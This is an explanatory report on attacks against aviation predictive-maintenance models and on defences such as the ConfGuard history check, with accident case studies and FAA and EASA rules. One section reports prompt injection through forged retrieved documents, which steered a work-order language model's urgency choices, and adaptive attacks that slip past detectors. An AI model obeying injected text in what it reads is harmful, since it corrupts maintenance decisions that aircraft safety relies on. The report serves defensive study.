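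In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in IoT-Enabled Predictive Maintenance with Time-Series Data Augmentation* (2024), Amato, Cirillo and colleagues at the University of Naples trained a detector on examples of attacks. Because such examples were scarce, they generated artificial ones with TimeGAN, a neural network that learns how sensor readings change over time and produces new sequences with similar patterns. A second network, trained on a balanced dataset, recognised attacks with an accuracy of 80 to 90%. The abstract lists N-CMAPSS as the data source, but the paper describes the four subsets of the older C-MAPSS.

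A detector that is accurate in tests can still raise mostly false alarms in service if false data is rare. Suppose one window of sensor data in 1,000 is false, and the detector is right 90% of the time on both genuine and false windows. For every 1,000 windows, it would raise about 100 false alarms and usually one correct one. A detector trained on examples of attacks may also miss attacks that differ from them.

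An attacker can also target the detector. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) found that gradient attacks from image research worked on neural networks that detect anomalies in sensor data.

### Authentication of messages

Message authentication can catch changes far too small for any statistical check to detect. The sending unit uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message, and the receiver rejects any message whose code doesn't match. Changing a temperature by even 0.01 degrees would cause a mismatch. If each message also contains a counter or the time, the receiver can reject old messages that an attacker resends.

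The code, like the digital signatures described earlier, can't detect a reading that was already false when the unit sent it. Murguia and Ruths note that malware on the receiving equipment could also let genuine measurements through and then alter them before use.

An airline could store the codes and check them again just before the model runs. But the codes would no longer match once ground software had converted the raw recording into engineering units, so the airline would have to keep the raw recording, check it, and repeat the conversion.

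### Comparing a prediction with the engine's own past

Some altered readings do no harm, so counting how many a detector misses can exaggerate the danger. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) tested a detector for attacks on energy forecasts and found that about 30% of the altered inputs the detector missed had no measurable effect on the forecast. ConfGuard therefore examines the model's prediction, and Arunkumar and colleagues judged ConfGuard by how many maintenance decisions an attacker could change.

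ConfGuard relies on the fact that an engine 80 cycles from failure will be 79 cycles from failure after its next flight. The team's model never predicts more than 125 cycles, so its estimate for a healthy engine may stay at 125 for a long time. The estimate should never rise, though, and once it drops below 125, it should fall by one with each cycle.

Real predictions are less regular, so ConfGuard compares each new one with the last 30 it accepted for the same engine. It subtracts from each earlier prediction the number of cycles that have passed since it was made, then takes the median. When checking for a rise, it skips this subtraction for predictions near the cap, because an engine's predictions may legitimately stay there. If the new prediction is too far above or below the median, ConfGuard sends the case to a person and leaves the prediction out of the history. It also sends a person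 any prediction very close to zero, because the margin of error extends too far below zero.

This made-up example uses five past predictions for an engine that has just completed cycle 201.

| Cycle | Predicted remaining life | Cycles since then | Expected life now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 84 | 5 | 79 |
| 197 | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| 198 | 85 | 3 | 82 |
| 199 | 79 | 2 | 77 |
| 200 | 81 | 1 | 80 |

The median of the last column is 79, so with a tolerance of 20 cycles, ConfGuard accepts any new prediction from 59 to 99. An untampered prediction of 77 passes. If an attacker lowers the prediction to 25 or raises it to 120, the case goes to a person. But an attacker could still lower it by 15 cycles, to 62, and the false prediction would pass.

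Arunkumar and colleagues set the tolerance using clean data. They ran the monitor over the complete records of test engines and widened the tolerance until the monitor should send, on average, no more than 5% of a clean engine's windows to a person. This guarantee needs at least 19 engine histories that resemble the fleet in service, or 99 for a target of 1%.

ConfGuard's tolerance had to be set from complete histories because one rejection can lead to more. With a tolerance set from individual windows and only five past predictions kept, ConfGuard sent 14% of clean windows to a person, nearly three times the target.

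Using 30 past predictions, ConfGuard sent 2.7% of the 10,196 test windows in FD001 (about 275) to a person when there was no attack. The researchers then calculated how often a concealed attack could change the maintenance decision under ConfGuard and under a fixed range check, which uses the same limits for every engine. They assumed that the attacker could move a prediction by up to 65 cycles, had one attempt against a history of unaltered predictions, and had to avoid triggering the monitor. The table gives the share of healthy cases open to a concealed false alert and the share of failing cases open to a concealed missed alert.

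| Data | Clean cases sent to a person by ConfGuard | False alert, range check | False alert, ConfGuard | Missed alert, range check | Missed alert, ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 2.7% | 52.9% | 4.6% | 15.1% | 0% |
| FD004 | 3.0% | 22.1% | 3.8% | 80.8% | 9.9% |
| MetroPT-3 | 7.5% | 99.8% | 10.4% | 50.0% | 18.3% |

MetroPT-3 contains recordings from an air-production unit on the Porto metro. It was the only data from real equipment in the study, and ConfGuard did worst on it. The recordings cover only two failures, too few for the 5% guarantee. The 2.5-day tolerance was also longer than the two-day limit for urgent maintenance.

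The study's result of zero missed alerts on FD001 depends on its definition of a missed alert. It counts one only when an engine has fewer than 25 cycles left and the attack leads the system to recommend no action. The system recommends no action only if at least 60 cycles remain after allowing for a margin of error of about 28, so the attacker would have to raise the prediction to about 88. An airline that removes engines at an estimate of 30 cycles would have less protection. With a tolerance of 20 cycles, an attacker could raise a prediction from 15 to 35 without triggering the check, and the airline would leave the engine on the wing.

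The paper is inconsistent about when a prediction triggers immediate maintenance. Under its written rule, this happens only if the whole margin of error lies below 25 cycles, which would require a negative prediction. Other calculations in the paper imply that maintenance starts once the lower end of the margin falls below 25, at a prediction of about 53. If the experiments used this second rule, an attacker could cause a false alert with a smaller change than at an airline that waits until the prediction falls to 30.

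### When the attacker knows the check

Arunkumar and colleagues also compared ConfGuard with other defences on FD001. The fixed attack applied the same perturbation to every window. The adaptive attacker calculated new changes to get past each defence. The figures are the percentages of healthy windows on which the attack caused a false alert.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
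| None | 70.2% | – |
| Rejecting uncertain predictions | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Outlier detector | 0% | 50.4% |
| ConfGuard's history check | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The outlier detector measured how far each sensor window was from normal data, allowing for how sensors vary together. It was the best defence against the fixed attack and sent only 1.9% of clean windows to a person. But that distance doesn't reliably show whether a prediction is wrong. On every window tested, the adaptive attacker found changes that stayed under the detector's threshold, and these shifted the prediction by a median of 54.1 cycles. ConfGuard instead limits how far the prediction can shift, whichever readings the attacker alters.

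That limit is useful only if the life predictor is fairly steady, because erratic predictions require a wide tolerance. In simulated fleets with smooth prediction errors, an attacker could conceal a false alert on 5.5% of healthy windows. The share was 28.5% with noisier errors and 65.9% when predictions stayed at the cap and then dropped suddenly as the engine began to wear out.

Arunkumar and colleagues found that a persistent attacker could still often succeed.

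An attacker might also try to trigger the check. In one test, false readings made ConfGuard send 96.1% of cases to a person, which made the automated system nearly useless. Engineers would notice so many referrals, but they would have to review each case or find another way to decide. The paper proposes no defence against this attack.

The history check doesn't work for the fault classifiers and anomaly detectors described earlier, because their outputs don't count down towards zero. It also assumes that nobody has altered the life predictor or ConfGuard. A backdoor that suddenly made a failing engine look healthy would probably trigger the check, because the predicted remaining life would jump, but the researchers didn't test this.

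### Language models that read manuals and raise work orders

Some maintenance software now includes a language model that can look up information and take actions. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes one that processes work orders for industrial equipment and recommends maintenance. Published aviation examples are closer to search tools. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) describes a system that searches the manual for the Cessna 172, a light aircraft, and *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (2026) adds suggestions about which tools a technician will need. These searches can go wrong without an attacker. In *CAMB* (2025), a set of tests on civil aviation maintenance, the models used to find relevant passages had limited factual accuracy. If a language model can also raise work orders, false text in a retrieved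 document can corrupt the decision too, even when every sensor reading is genuine. For example, a forged service bulletin could call for an immediate engine replacement.

In Arunkumar and colleagues' tests, false text made a language model choose the attacker's level of urgency in 29% of cases, even with a prompt written to prevent this. ConfGuard reduced the figure to 0% because separate software works out the urgency from the predicted remaining life, which the text can't change, and rejects any work order with a different urgency. The language model itself is no harder to fool, and text that changed the part number, the technician's qualifications or the date still succeeded in 16% of cases, compared with 18% without ConfGuard. Stopping those changes required a further check on where each value came from. Used alone, the urgency check also raised the success rate of sensor attacks from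 54% to 88%, because it enforced whatever decision the false prediction implied. Adding the history check lowered that rate to 12%.

### What happens after a repair?

Remaining life never rises in C-MAPSS because nobody repairs the simulated engines. In service, a workshop might replace worn compressor blades, and the estimate could rightly jump from 20 cycles to 125. ConfGuard would send that prediction to a person and leave it out of the history, so it would compare the next prediction with the same old values and could reject that too. Arunkumar and colleagues write that any genuine jump in the estimate could cause this problem, but their tests included no repairs.

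An airline would therefore have to clear an engine's history after a major repair. A forged repair record could then remove the protection, so someone should confirm the repair with the workshop before clearing the history. ConfGuard would also have no earlier predictions to compare with the first one after the repair, so an engineer would need to review that prediction. The history also has to be linked to the engine's serial number, because airlines move engines between aircraft.

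Replacing a sensor is harder to deal with. If the old sensor read 3 °C too high and the new one is accurate, the engine will appear to run cooler even though it is just as worn, and the model may raise its estimate of remaining life. With a window of 30 cycles, the new readings replace the old ones one flight at a time, so the estimate may climb over several weeks. ConfGuard might accept the climb or reject part of it, depending on how fast and how large it is. Clearing the history would be a mistake, because the old predictions still contain information about the engine's wear. Engineers could instead measure the difference between the two sensors, correct the older readings and recalculate the past predictions.

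Sudden damage also breaks the rule, so if a bird strike cuts an engine's remaining life from 100 cycles to 20, ConfGuard will treat the correct prediction as suspicious. Sending the prediction to a person is reasonable, as long as that person inspects the engine before blaming the data.

Routine events can raise an engine's estimated remaining life by a few cycles even when the sensor data is accurate. Mechanics wash dirt out of compressors, which restores some performance, and an engine may wear more slowly after the airline moves it to gentler routes. A tolerance based on C-MAPSS doesn't account for these events, so an airline would have to set its own using data from engines that have been through washes, repairs and sensor changes.

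## Would a wrong prediction make an aircraft unsafe?

A wrong prediction would rarely make an airliner unsafe by itself, because inspections, cockpit warnings and other checks that don't use the model can still catch a fault it misses. The danger grows if an airline drops some of those checks because it trusts the model, or if false alerts lead engineers to ignore real ones. In a 2009 accident that involved no data tampering, a helicopter crashed in the North Sea, killing all 16 people on board. Its monitoring system had recorded hundreds of warnings before the crash, and engineers had misidentified the one metal particle they found.

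### What else could catch the fault?

In the earlier example of a missed alert, false readings make a worn engine with 15 cycles left appear to have 80, so the airline schedules no work. Several other checks could still reveal the fault or limit the harm.

| Check | What it could do | Would the false data affect it? | If the airline relies on predictions instead of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
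| Scheduled inspection | Find leaks, damage and visible wear | No | Disappears or happens less often |
| Borescope check (a camera on a thin tube) | Find damaged blades inside the engine | No | Happens only after an alert |
| Oil and filter checks | Find metal from worn bearings or gears | Not if a mechanic looks at the part | May happen only after an alert |
| Fixed life limit | Remove a critical part after a set number of flights | Only if the attacker also changes the flight count | Remains |
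| Cockpit warnings | Tell the crew about overheating, vibration or low oil pressure | Not if the attacker changed data on the ground | Remain |
| Second engine | Keep the aircraft flying after the first fails | Possibly, if the same model monitors both | Remains |
| Engineer's judgement | Notice a trend that makes no sense | Yes, if the engineer sees only the false readings | Weakens, because fewer people look at the engine |

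An attacker would usually have to hide the fault for weeks. Seth Babcock of Collins Aerospace said that parts rarely fail overnight and that his team aims to give an average of 30 days' warning (Baldwin, 2023, *Predictive maintenance offers a crucial step forward*). During that time, mechanics could find the fault while doing other work.

Airlines also find many failures without a prediction. David Miret Mora, technical director of the parts company AJW Group, told Baldwin about an algorithm that looks for electrical failures in a pressure-regulating valve. It identified 20.9% of the valves that needed removal in a year, and traditional maintenance found the rest. An attacker who suppressed that algorithm's alerts would affect about a fifth of the removals.

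Many predictions concern reliability more than safety. NBAA, a US business aviation association, quotes a specialist who points out that a part can fall below an operator's reliability standard while the aircraft is still airworthy under the manufacturer's limits. If an attacker hides that kind of decline, the likely result is a delay when the part fails.

Engine failures can be more serious. Mode and colleagues write that late maintenance may lead to engine failures in flight, which they call catastrophic. Mode and Hoque say more cautiously that an engine failure might cost lives in the worst case. A twin-engine airliner must be able to continue a take-off and land after losing one engine, and crews practise this regularly. Most engine shutdowns therefore end in a diversion.

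The worst case is an engine that throws out heavy fragments. In 1989, a fan disc broke apart on a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crew lost normal control of the aircraft, and 112 people died. The disc was well short of its life limit, and an inspection had missed a crack in it, so neither life limits nor inspections prevent every failure.

However, the life predictors in the C-MAPSS experiments track lost efficiency and airflow. They don't detect disc cracks, which the simulator doesn't model. Hiding a prediction of gradual compressor wear would therefore be a poor way to cause a disc failure. None of the experiments tested whether a false prediction would lead to an engine failure, so they give no estimate of how often that would happen.

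### When a prediction replaces an inspection

The table shows the share of faults that would go unnoticed if a model and a scheduled inspection each missed 10% of faults, independently of each other.

| Checks in use | No attack | Attacker hides every fault from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection only | 10% | 10% |
| Model and inspection | 1% | 10% |
| Model only | 10% | 100% |

If the airline uses the model alongside its existing inspections, an attacker can at most take away the benefit the model added. If the airline has replaced an inspection with the model, the same attack leaves nothing to catch the fault before it produces symptoms in flight. Dropping a mandatory inspection requires official approval.

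In practice the two errors are probably connected. A mechanic who has just read that an engine is healthy may inspect it less carefully, so adding a model could make inspections less effective even if they stay on the schedule.

An airline might also keep the inspection but do it less often. Suppose a certain kind of damage becomes visible to mechanics 600 flights before failure. With inspections every 500 flights, at least one always falls within that period. If the airline extends the interval to 1,500 flights because a model monitors the engine in between, mechanics would inspect the engine in time for only 40% of such faults. Detecting the other 60% would depend on the model, and an attacker could hide them from it.

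### What a false alert sets off

An engineer normally reviews an alert before anyone touches the aircraft. Suresh Narayanan, who runs the maintenance company Jets MRO, told NBAA that monitoring typically leads to action when a model estimates a 70 to 80% probability of failure within a set time. Action may also follow when a trend approaches the manufacturer's limit or several related readings get worse together. An attacker who alters one reading slightly might therefore trigger an alert but no maintenance work.

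If the engineer accepts the alert, a mechanic may inspect the engine with a borescope or remove a suspect part. The aircraft may leave late or miss its flights. A workshop then tests the part, finds nothing wrong and returns it. The industry records this result as "no fault found". The airline has paid for labour, transport, testing and a spare, and may have compensated passengers.

Gregg (2019), who managed predictive engineering at Delta Air Lines, reported in *PHM for Aviation MROs* that 25,000 alerts at the airline had led to 2,500 maintenance actions, or 10%. Gregg did not say that the other 22,500 alerts were false. Some may have been repeats, or warnings about parts that could wait.

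Delta TechOps, the airline's maintenance division, reports a success rate of over 95% for its failure predictions, which it checks by bench-testing removed parts. The figures are compatible if engineers discard most alerts and act on the ones they trust. Most false alerts from an attacker would then waste engineers' time without grounding an aircraft.

Well-run predictive alerts are worth protecting. Delta Air Lines cut its maintenance cancellations from 5,647 in 2010 to 55 in 2018. Delta credits the alerts with reducing cancellations, but the totals don't separate their effect from that of other improvements.

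Other companies have had more trouble. Miret Mora described to Baldwin an extreme case in which using an algorithm increased removals of a part by 118% and the cost by more than 250%. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported in October 2026 that maintenance companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk.

### Why a few more false alerts matter

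Suppose an airline monitors 1,000 engines, of which five are developing a fault. Its model catches 90% of faults and raises a false alert on 1% of healthy engines. The share of alerts that are real is

(5 × 0.90) / (5 × 0.90 + 995 × 0.01) = 4.5 / 14.45 ≈ 31%

More than two-thirds of the alerts are false, because healthy engines outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1. The table also shows two attacks, one that triples the false-alert rate to 3% and one that halves the share of faults the model catches. The numbers are averages, so they include fractions.

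| | No attack | More false alerts | More missed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| False alerts | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 31% | 13% | 18% |
| Faults with no alert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

With more false alerts, engineers must investigate about eight alerts to find one fault, instead of about three. If they lose patience and investigate only half the alerts, chosen at random, they will find an average of 2.25 faults and miss 2.75. They would miss the same number if the attacker had hidden half the faults from the model. So an attacker who can cause only false alerts could still cause real faults to go unrepaired.

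The attacks differ in how easily the airline would notice them. If alerts occur independently, a normal total of 14 will often vary by about four in either direction. The airline would notice a rise to 34 immediately, but a fall to 12 would look like chance. To detect that attack, the airline would have to compare the alerts with the faults that mechanics find.

Engineers might respond to many false alerts by raising the model's alert threshold. Boeing describes adjusting the logic and frequency of its alerts to reduce clutter for customers. Such changes are sensible when a poor rule causes the false alerts, but if an attacker is causing them, a higher threshold could hide early faults on every engine.

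Needless work also carries some risk, because a mechanic who opens a healthy system can make a mistake or leave behind misleading evidence. In the 2009 helicopter accident, engineers partly discounted a metal particle because recent maintenance could have produced it.

### The loss of G-REDL

G-REDL was a Super Puma helicopter that carried workers to and from North Sea oil platforms. On April 1, 2009, its main gearbox failed during a flight to Aberdeen, and the rotor separated about 20 seconds after the first cockpit warning. Jarvis and Sleight investigated the accident for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch and traced the failure to a fatigue crack in one of the gears (*Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, 2011).

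The helicopter had a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), which recorded vibration and signs of metal in the gearbox oil. A magnetic detector caught metal particles, and a particle large enough to connect two contacts for 15 seconds triggered a warning. Mechanics normally copied the data to a ground computer each day.

| Date | Sign | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | 667 warnings of metal in the gearbox | The ground computer displayed no alert |
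| March 25 | 170 more warnings, then one particle on the detector | Engineers took the particle for harmless plating |
| March 25 | Abnormal vibration trend on a different gear | Engineers asked the manufacturer for advice |
| March 26–31 | No warnings and no more particles | The helicopter kept flying, with extra checks |
| April 1 | Four warnings in the last minutes of the flight | The crew had no display for them |

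The warnings on March 24 went unnoticed because the system's data card had not closed down properly, possibly because it was full. The ground computer received all the data, and an engineer could have found the warnings by going through the menus. But the summary screens showed no alert, and the computer did not print its usual health report. The operator had seen this problem before but did not know that it suppressed alerts.

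The 667 warnings were weaker evidence than their number suggests. Most came 15 or 16 seconds apart, which is hard to explain with a loose particle. Jarvis and Sleight considered a recording problem but could not establish the cause.

On March 25, the computer displayed the new warnings. Engineers checked the detector and found nothing, but when they checked again later that day, they found a particle 2.88 millimetres long. It had come from the gear that would fail a week later. One engineer didn't find the particle unusual, because they had replaced the rotor head on March 1 and that job often leaves particles behind. Even so, the operator began planning to replace the gearbox.

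The vibration trend then complicated the diagnosis. The engineers thought they had a complex gearbox problem and discussed it with the manufacturer by phone and email. The two sides' accounts differ, but the manufacturer's specialist believed the metal had come from another part of the gearbox. The engineers did not use the standard written form, which might have exposed the misunderstanding.

The manufacturer's recommended procedure for identifying the particle gave written descriptions and simple chemical tests but no photographs. The engineers decided from the particle's appearance that it was silver or cadmium plating, which the procedure called "unimportant", and the operator cancelled the gearbox replacement. The engineers also did not follow another procedure, which called for opening that part of the gearbox and looking for more metal.

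The manufacturer later found that the vibration trend was an error in the ground computer. According to Jarvis and Sleight, if the engineers had found only the particle, they would probably have followed the correct procedure without consulting the manufacturer. A false alert about one gear may therefore have kept them from investigating a real warning about another.

Vibration monitoring showed nothing useful about the failing gear. Some of its measurements were invalid because the system used the wrong speed ratios. After the accident, GE Aviation applied an anomaly detector that compared G-REDL's readings with those of a healthy fleet, but the failing gear's data still looked normal. The helicopter maker reviewed other cases of surface damage to these gears' bearings and found no change in vibration in any of them. Engineers had discovered all of those cases through metal in the oil.

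The vibration readings therefore contained no sign of the fault for an attacker to hide. A learned model with accurate data would probably have missed the fault too, because the readings it needed didn't exist. Jarvis and Sleight recommended another way to detect faults, such as regular laboratory analysis of the oil. The manufacturer had stopped supporting that analysis in 1986, arguing that magnetic detectors, filters and other existing checks were enough.

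The data-card failure had the same effect as an attacker suppressing an alert for a day. But engineers saw similar warnings the next day, so the missing alert probably mattered less than their mistake about the particle. Human review can fail even when nobody has hidden the evidence. Before an earlier accident in Brunei in 1980, staff had seen large amounts of metal from a similar gearbox for six weeks. They misread the permitted amount because of an unfamiliar metric term, and all 12 people on board died.

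The G-REDL accident is a poor guide to how often a missed alert would make an airliner crash, because the helicopter's two engines both drove one main gearbox, which had no backup. But the accident does weaken the assumption that several layers of checking will fail independently. The engineers also examined the oil filter and filtered the drained oil, and found no more metal. However, magnets inside the gearbox could trap debris before it reached the oil filter or the main gearbox detector, so one design feature weakened several checks at once.

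### Would an attacker choose a more direct target?

Mode and colleagues raise the objection that someone who can reach an aircraft's sensors or wiring could attack its navigation or landing systems instead of its maintenance predictions. They reply that existing defences are more likely to detect a direct attack than false readings within a sensor's normal range.

The objection is strong when the attacker is on the aircraft. Mode and colleagues cite an article that treated a cyberattack as a possible cause of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Investigators instead found that flight-control software had acted on false readings from a single sensor. The crashes show how quickly a false reading can do harm when software uses it to control the aircraft, whereas a false maintenance reading can only hide existing damage or cause unnecessary work.

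The argument that an attacker would have more direct ways to affect an aircraft is much weaker for an intruder on the ground. Access to a maintenance database doesn't give access to flight controls, so secretly changing the data may be the most direct way the intruder has. They could also steal the data or lock the company out of it, and which they would prefer depends on what they want.

Criminals usually want money soon. Ransomware pressures victims to pay within hours, while a hidden change earns nothing until someone knows about it. A criminal could threaten an airline by announcing that some of its records are false, and checking them would be expensive even if the threat was a bluff. But that attack relies on publicity, so the reply about secrecy doesn't help to explain it.

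A state has more use for secrecy. It could spend years in a network, and it might want to reduce the number of aircraft an opponent can fly during a crisis. False alerts would suit that purpose better than missed ones because the state could choose when to cause them. If it made the system miss a fault, it could not choose which engine failed or when, and the failure might kill its own citizens or provoke retaliation.

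A competing airline or maintenance company could gain if a rival's aircraft were late or its model seemed unreliable. Subtle false alerts would serve this purpose because customers would blame the product. But the gain would be uncertain, and an attacker who was caught could be prosecuted and lose the business. A repair shop that earns money each time a part is removed has a simpler motive, although it could exaggerate its findings without attacking a model.

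An insider may already have permission to change the data. A mechanic who skipped a job could alter a record to hide it, and an employee with a grudge could cause trouble that looks like a clerical error. Such changes are easier and safer for them than breaking into a flight system.

But insiders can also tamper with the aircraft directly. In 2019, an American Airlines mechanic in Miami disabled part of the system that measures airspeed on a Boeing 737. The pilots received an error message and abandoned the take-off. The mechanic later told investigators that he had hoped for overtime work. A false alert could also have created unnecessary maintenance, but his method required no knowledge of software.

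### One aircraft or a whole fleet

Hiding faults by suppressing alerts is an unreliable way to harm a chosen aircraft, because the aircraft will usually have no fault to hide. If five in every 1,000 engines have a developing fault, as in the earlier example, a given twin-engine aircraft has about a 1% chance of a fault in at least one engine.

A large fleet will almost always have some faults that an attacker could hide. If GE Aerospace used one machine-learning model for all 44,000 engines it monitors, and they had faults at the same rate (0.5%), 220 engines would be developing a fault. If the model caught 90% of those faults and other checks caught 90% of the rest, about two would be missed.

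| | No attack | Attacker hides every fault from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the model catches | 198 | 0 |
| Faults that other checks find without an alert | 20 | 198 |
| Faults that nobody finds in time | 2 | 22 |

The attack adds 20 unnoticed faults, but it also leaves mechanics to find 198 faults that the model should have predicted. Mode and colleagues' changes to the data may be hard to see in a single sensor reading, but a manufacturer that collects repair findings from a whole fleet would probably notice so many missed predictions.

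An attacker could make the attack harder to detect by hiding only one rare fault, or only one airline's faults, but this would also reduce the harm. The worst case is a serious fault that other checks would probably miss and that is so rare that nobody would notice the missing alerts.

Reliance on a few manufacturers makes fleet-wide errors more likely, with or without an attacker. *Predictive Maintenance Uptake High Despite Privacy, Security Challenges* (Batey, 2026) reports that panelists at a London conference said an overwhelming majority of business aviation customers use their manufacturer's predictive maintenance services. The panelists came from companies that sell these services, so they had an interest in making them sound popular. Customers may share human reviewers as well as models, since Collins Aerospace told Baldwin that a dedicated team monitors alerts for its customers.

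A shared model also weakens the protection that a second engine provides. Suppose each engine has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unexpected failure on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that both engines fail on the same flight is 1 in 10 billion. An attack that makes each failure ten times as likely raises that chance a hundredfold, to 1 in 100 million. The chance is still very small because two hidden faults would usually cause failures on different days.

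Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft far from land generally avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during the same visit, in case the mechanic repeats a mistake. If one model monitors both engines, the monitoring has no such separation.

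## What do aviation rules require?

US aviation rules are strictest about maintenance data when an airline uses a monitoring system in place of an approved inspection. If the airline treats the system's predictions only as advice, it needs no approval. Since February 2026, EU rules have required airlines and maintenance companies to manage information-security risks that could affect safety, and these rules can apply to both uses. No aviation rule in force appears to require anyone to test a maintenance model against poisoned training data or input data altered to mislead it.

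Suppose an airline sends engine data to another company's cloud-based maintenance platform. An intruder alters the readings there, so the platform predicts that an engine with 15 cycles left has 80. The sensors, the aircraft's computers and the original recording are unaltered. Which rules apply depends mainly on how the airline uses the prediction.

### Advisory use and approved credit

In advisory use, the model's prediction can lead to extra work, but the airline still carries out every required inspection on schedule. With approved credit, the regulator has agreed that monitoring may replace or change a required task, so the airline may skip an inspection if the data show a healthy engine.

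The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (advisory circular AC 43-218, 2022) explains how US airlines can obtain credit. The FAA must first approve the monitoring system's design, as part of the aircraft or as a later modification. The airline then applies to use the system on a particular fleet, giving at least 90 days' notice. The authorisation, called D302, is optional. The FAA introduced it in July 2022 through *OpSpec/MSpec/LOA D302, Integrated Aircraft Health Management Program*.

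| | Advisory use | Approved credit |
|---|---|---|
| FAA approval | None needed if the work has no influence on airworthiness | Needed for the system's design and for the airline's use of it |
| Effect of the false 80-cycle prediction | The airline schedules no extra work | The airline may also skip the inspection that monitoring replaced |
| Data protection in the circular | No specific requirement | Similar to that for electronic maintenance records |

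Airlines often do maintenance earlier than they have to. In an FAA example, a brake has an approved alert at 2% of wear remaining, but an airline might replace it at 5% to avoid a larger repair bill. If an attacker hides only the 5% alert, the airline pays more for the repair. If both alerts depend on the same falsified reading, the airline could miss the approved 2% alert too.

The line between the two uses is less clear when an inspection is optional. An engineer who sees an odd vibration trend might consider a borescope check that no schedule requires, then decide against it because the model predicts 80 more cycles. This still looks like advisory use because the airline hasn't changed any approved task, but the false prediction has prevented an inspection.

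### How monitoring can replace an inspection

Maintenance programmes for airliners usually start with MSG-3, a method that the trade group Airlines for America publishes. Working groups from manufacturers and airlines, with regulators attending, consider how each system could fail, whether the crew would notice, and whether the failure would threaten safety. They then choose a task, such as lubrication, inspection or replacement, and decide how often mechanics should do it.

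Recent editions of MSG-3 add a step in which the group, after choosing a task, asks whether health monitoring would achieve the same purpose. If it would, airlines can use monitoring instead. If it would achieve only part of that purpose, they combine it with some manual work. For example, temperature data might reveal a compressor losing efficiency but not a crack in a disc, so monitoring could replace a check for the first problem but not the second.

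MSG-3 deals with wear and failure, not sabotage. A working group could correctly conclude that temperature data reveal compressor wear without considering whether someone could falsify the data. Protection against falsified data has to come from the system's approval and the airline's procedures.

Two standards from the engineering organisation SAE International help companies prepare for approval. *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025) covers equipment on the aircraft and on the ground. It bases the required integrity on the harm a monitoring failure could cause. *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* covers engines. Under this standard, the applicant and the regulator agree on the integrity level and the protective measures.

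Monitoring data can also change inspection intervals. The FAA allows airlines to use data from approved systems as evidence for longer intervals, and encourages them to share data with the manufacturer to support worldwide changes to the schedule. Falsified readings could therefore help justify fewer inspections at airlines the intruder never targeted. An intruder would probably have to alter records from many engines, because a manufacturer wouldn't normally change a worldwide schedule based on data from one engine.

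### Would the FAA's conditions stop the false prediction?

If the airline in the example had credit for replacing a compressor inspection, the manufacturer would have had to rate how critical the monitored system is and set security standards for sending, analysing and storing its data. The rating is automatically "critical" when monitoring is used to meet a regulatory requirement, such as the FAA's requirement for engine monitoring on twin-engine flights far from an airport. The FAA also expects ground equipment to be as accurate and trustworthy as the rest of the system, although most of it is ordinary commercial equipment.

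These conditions could keep the intruder out. If they failed, the airline's other procedures might not reveal the change, because many of them deal with missing data. When readings don't arrive, the airline may have to send a mechanic to do the original inspection. But the intruder in the example leaves the platform with a complete set of readings that have the wrong values, so nothing prompts the airline to send the mechanic.

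The circular doesn't specifically address learned models either. It defines an alert level as a predetermined value that the manufacturer sets during certification, which suits a fixed limit such as a minimum tyre pressure. Suppose the approved rule is to remove an engine when the model predicts 30 remaining cycles. If engineers retrain the model on poisoned records, it might predict 45 cycles for an engine with 20 left. The airline would then remove that engine later than intended, even though the approved limit is still 30. The FAA requires airlines to analyse how changes to a monitored fleet affect their authorisation, but the circular contains no specific requirements for training data or retraining.

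Later inspections could still reveal the problem. Under the circular, monitoring should feed into the programme that larger airlines use to check whether their maintenance is working. Smaller operators without such a programme need a way to report when an approved system misses a fault it should have found, or detects one that a workshop can't confirm. A cluster of such reports from one platform would be a good reason to compare its data with the original recordings.

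Even with credit, monitoring cannot replace a "required inspection item", a check that someone other than the mechanic who did the work must perform because a mistake could endanger the aircraft. An airline that hires another company to run its monitoring remains responsible for the programme. The circular is guidance, so an airline may propose another way to meet the underlying regulations.

### Europe's rule on information security

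Part-IS, the EU's information-security rule for aviation, can apply to the false prediction even when the airline uses the model only for advice. It consists of two regulations. Regulation 2022/1645 covers airports and the companies that design and produce aircraft, and has applied since October 16, 2025. Regulation 2023/203 covers airlines, maintenance companies and the organisations that manage an aircraft's continuing airworthiness, among others. It has applied since February 22, 2026, according to *Part-IS is now fully applicable* (Papageorgiou, 2026), on the website of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Some organisations that work only on light aircraft are exempt, according to EASA's *Information Security (Part-IS)*.

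Each organisation must identify information-security risks that could affect aviation safety, reduce those it considers unacceptable, and watch for incidents. It must report serious incidents to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about them. According to EASA (2024), some organisations can count compliance with certain other security rules towards Part-IS, but they must still meet the separate Part-IS reporting requirement.

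The airline in the example would have to consider what could happen if someone falsified data on the platform. It might compare the platform's readings with the original recordings, which would expose this intruder. Or it might reasonably rate the risk as low because its scheduled inspections remain in place. Part-IS doesn't prescribe a particular check on the data or a test of the model. The 72-hour limit wouldn't help until someone discovered the intrusion.

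A cloud company without an aviation approval isn't directly subject to Part-IS. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in flight operations, says the rule applies only to organisations that EASA regulates, so the airline has to manage the supplier by contract. The law firm Jones Day (2026) advises aviation companies to review their contracts with critical suppliers. A useful contract would give the airline access to the platform's logs and require the supplier to report any tampering.

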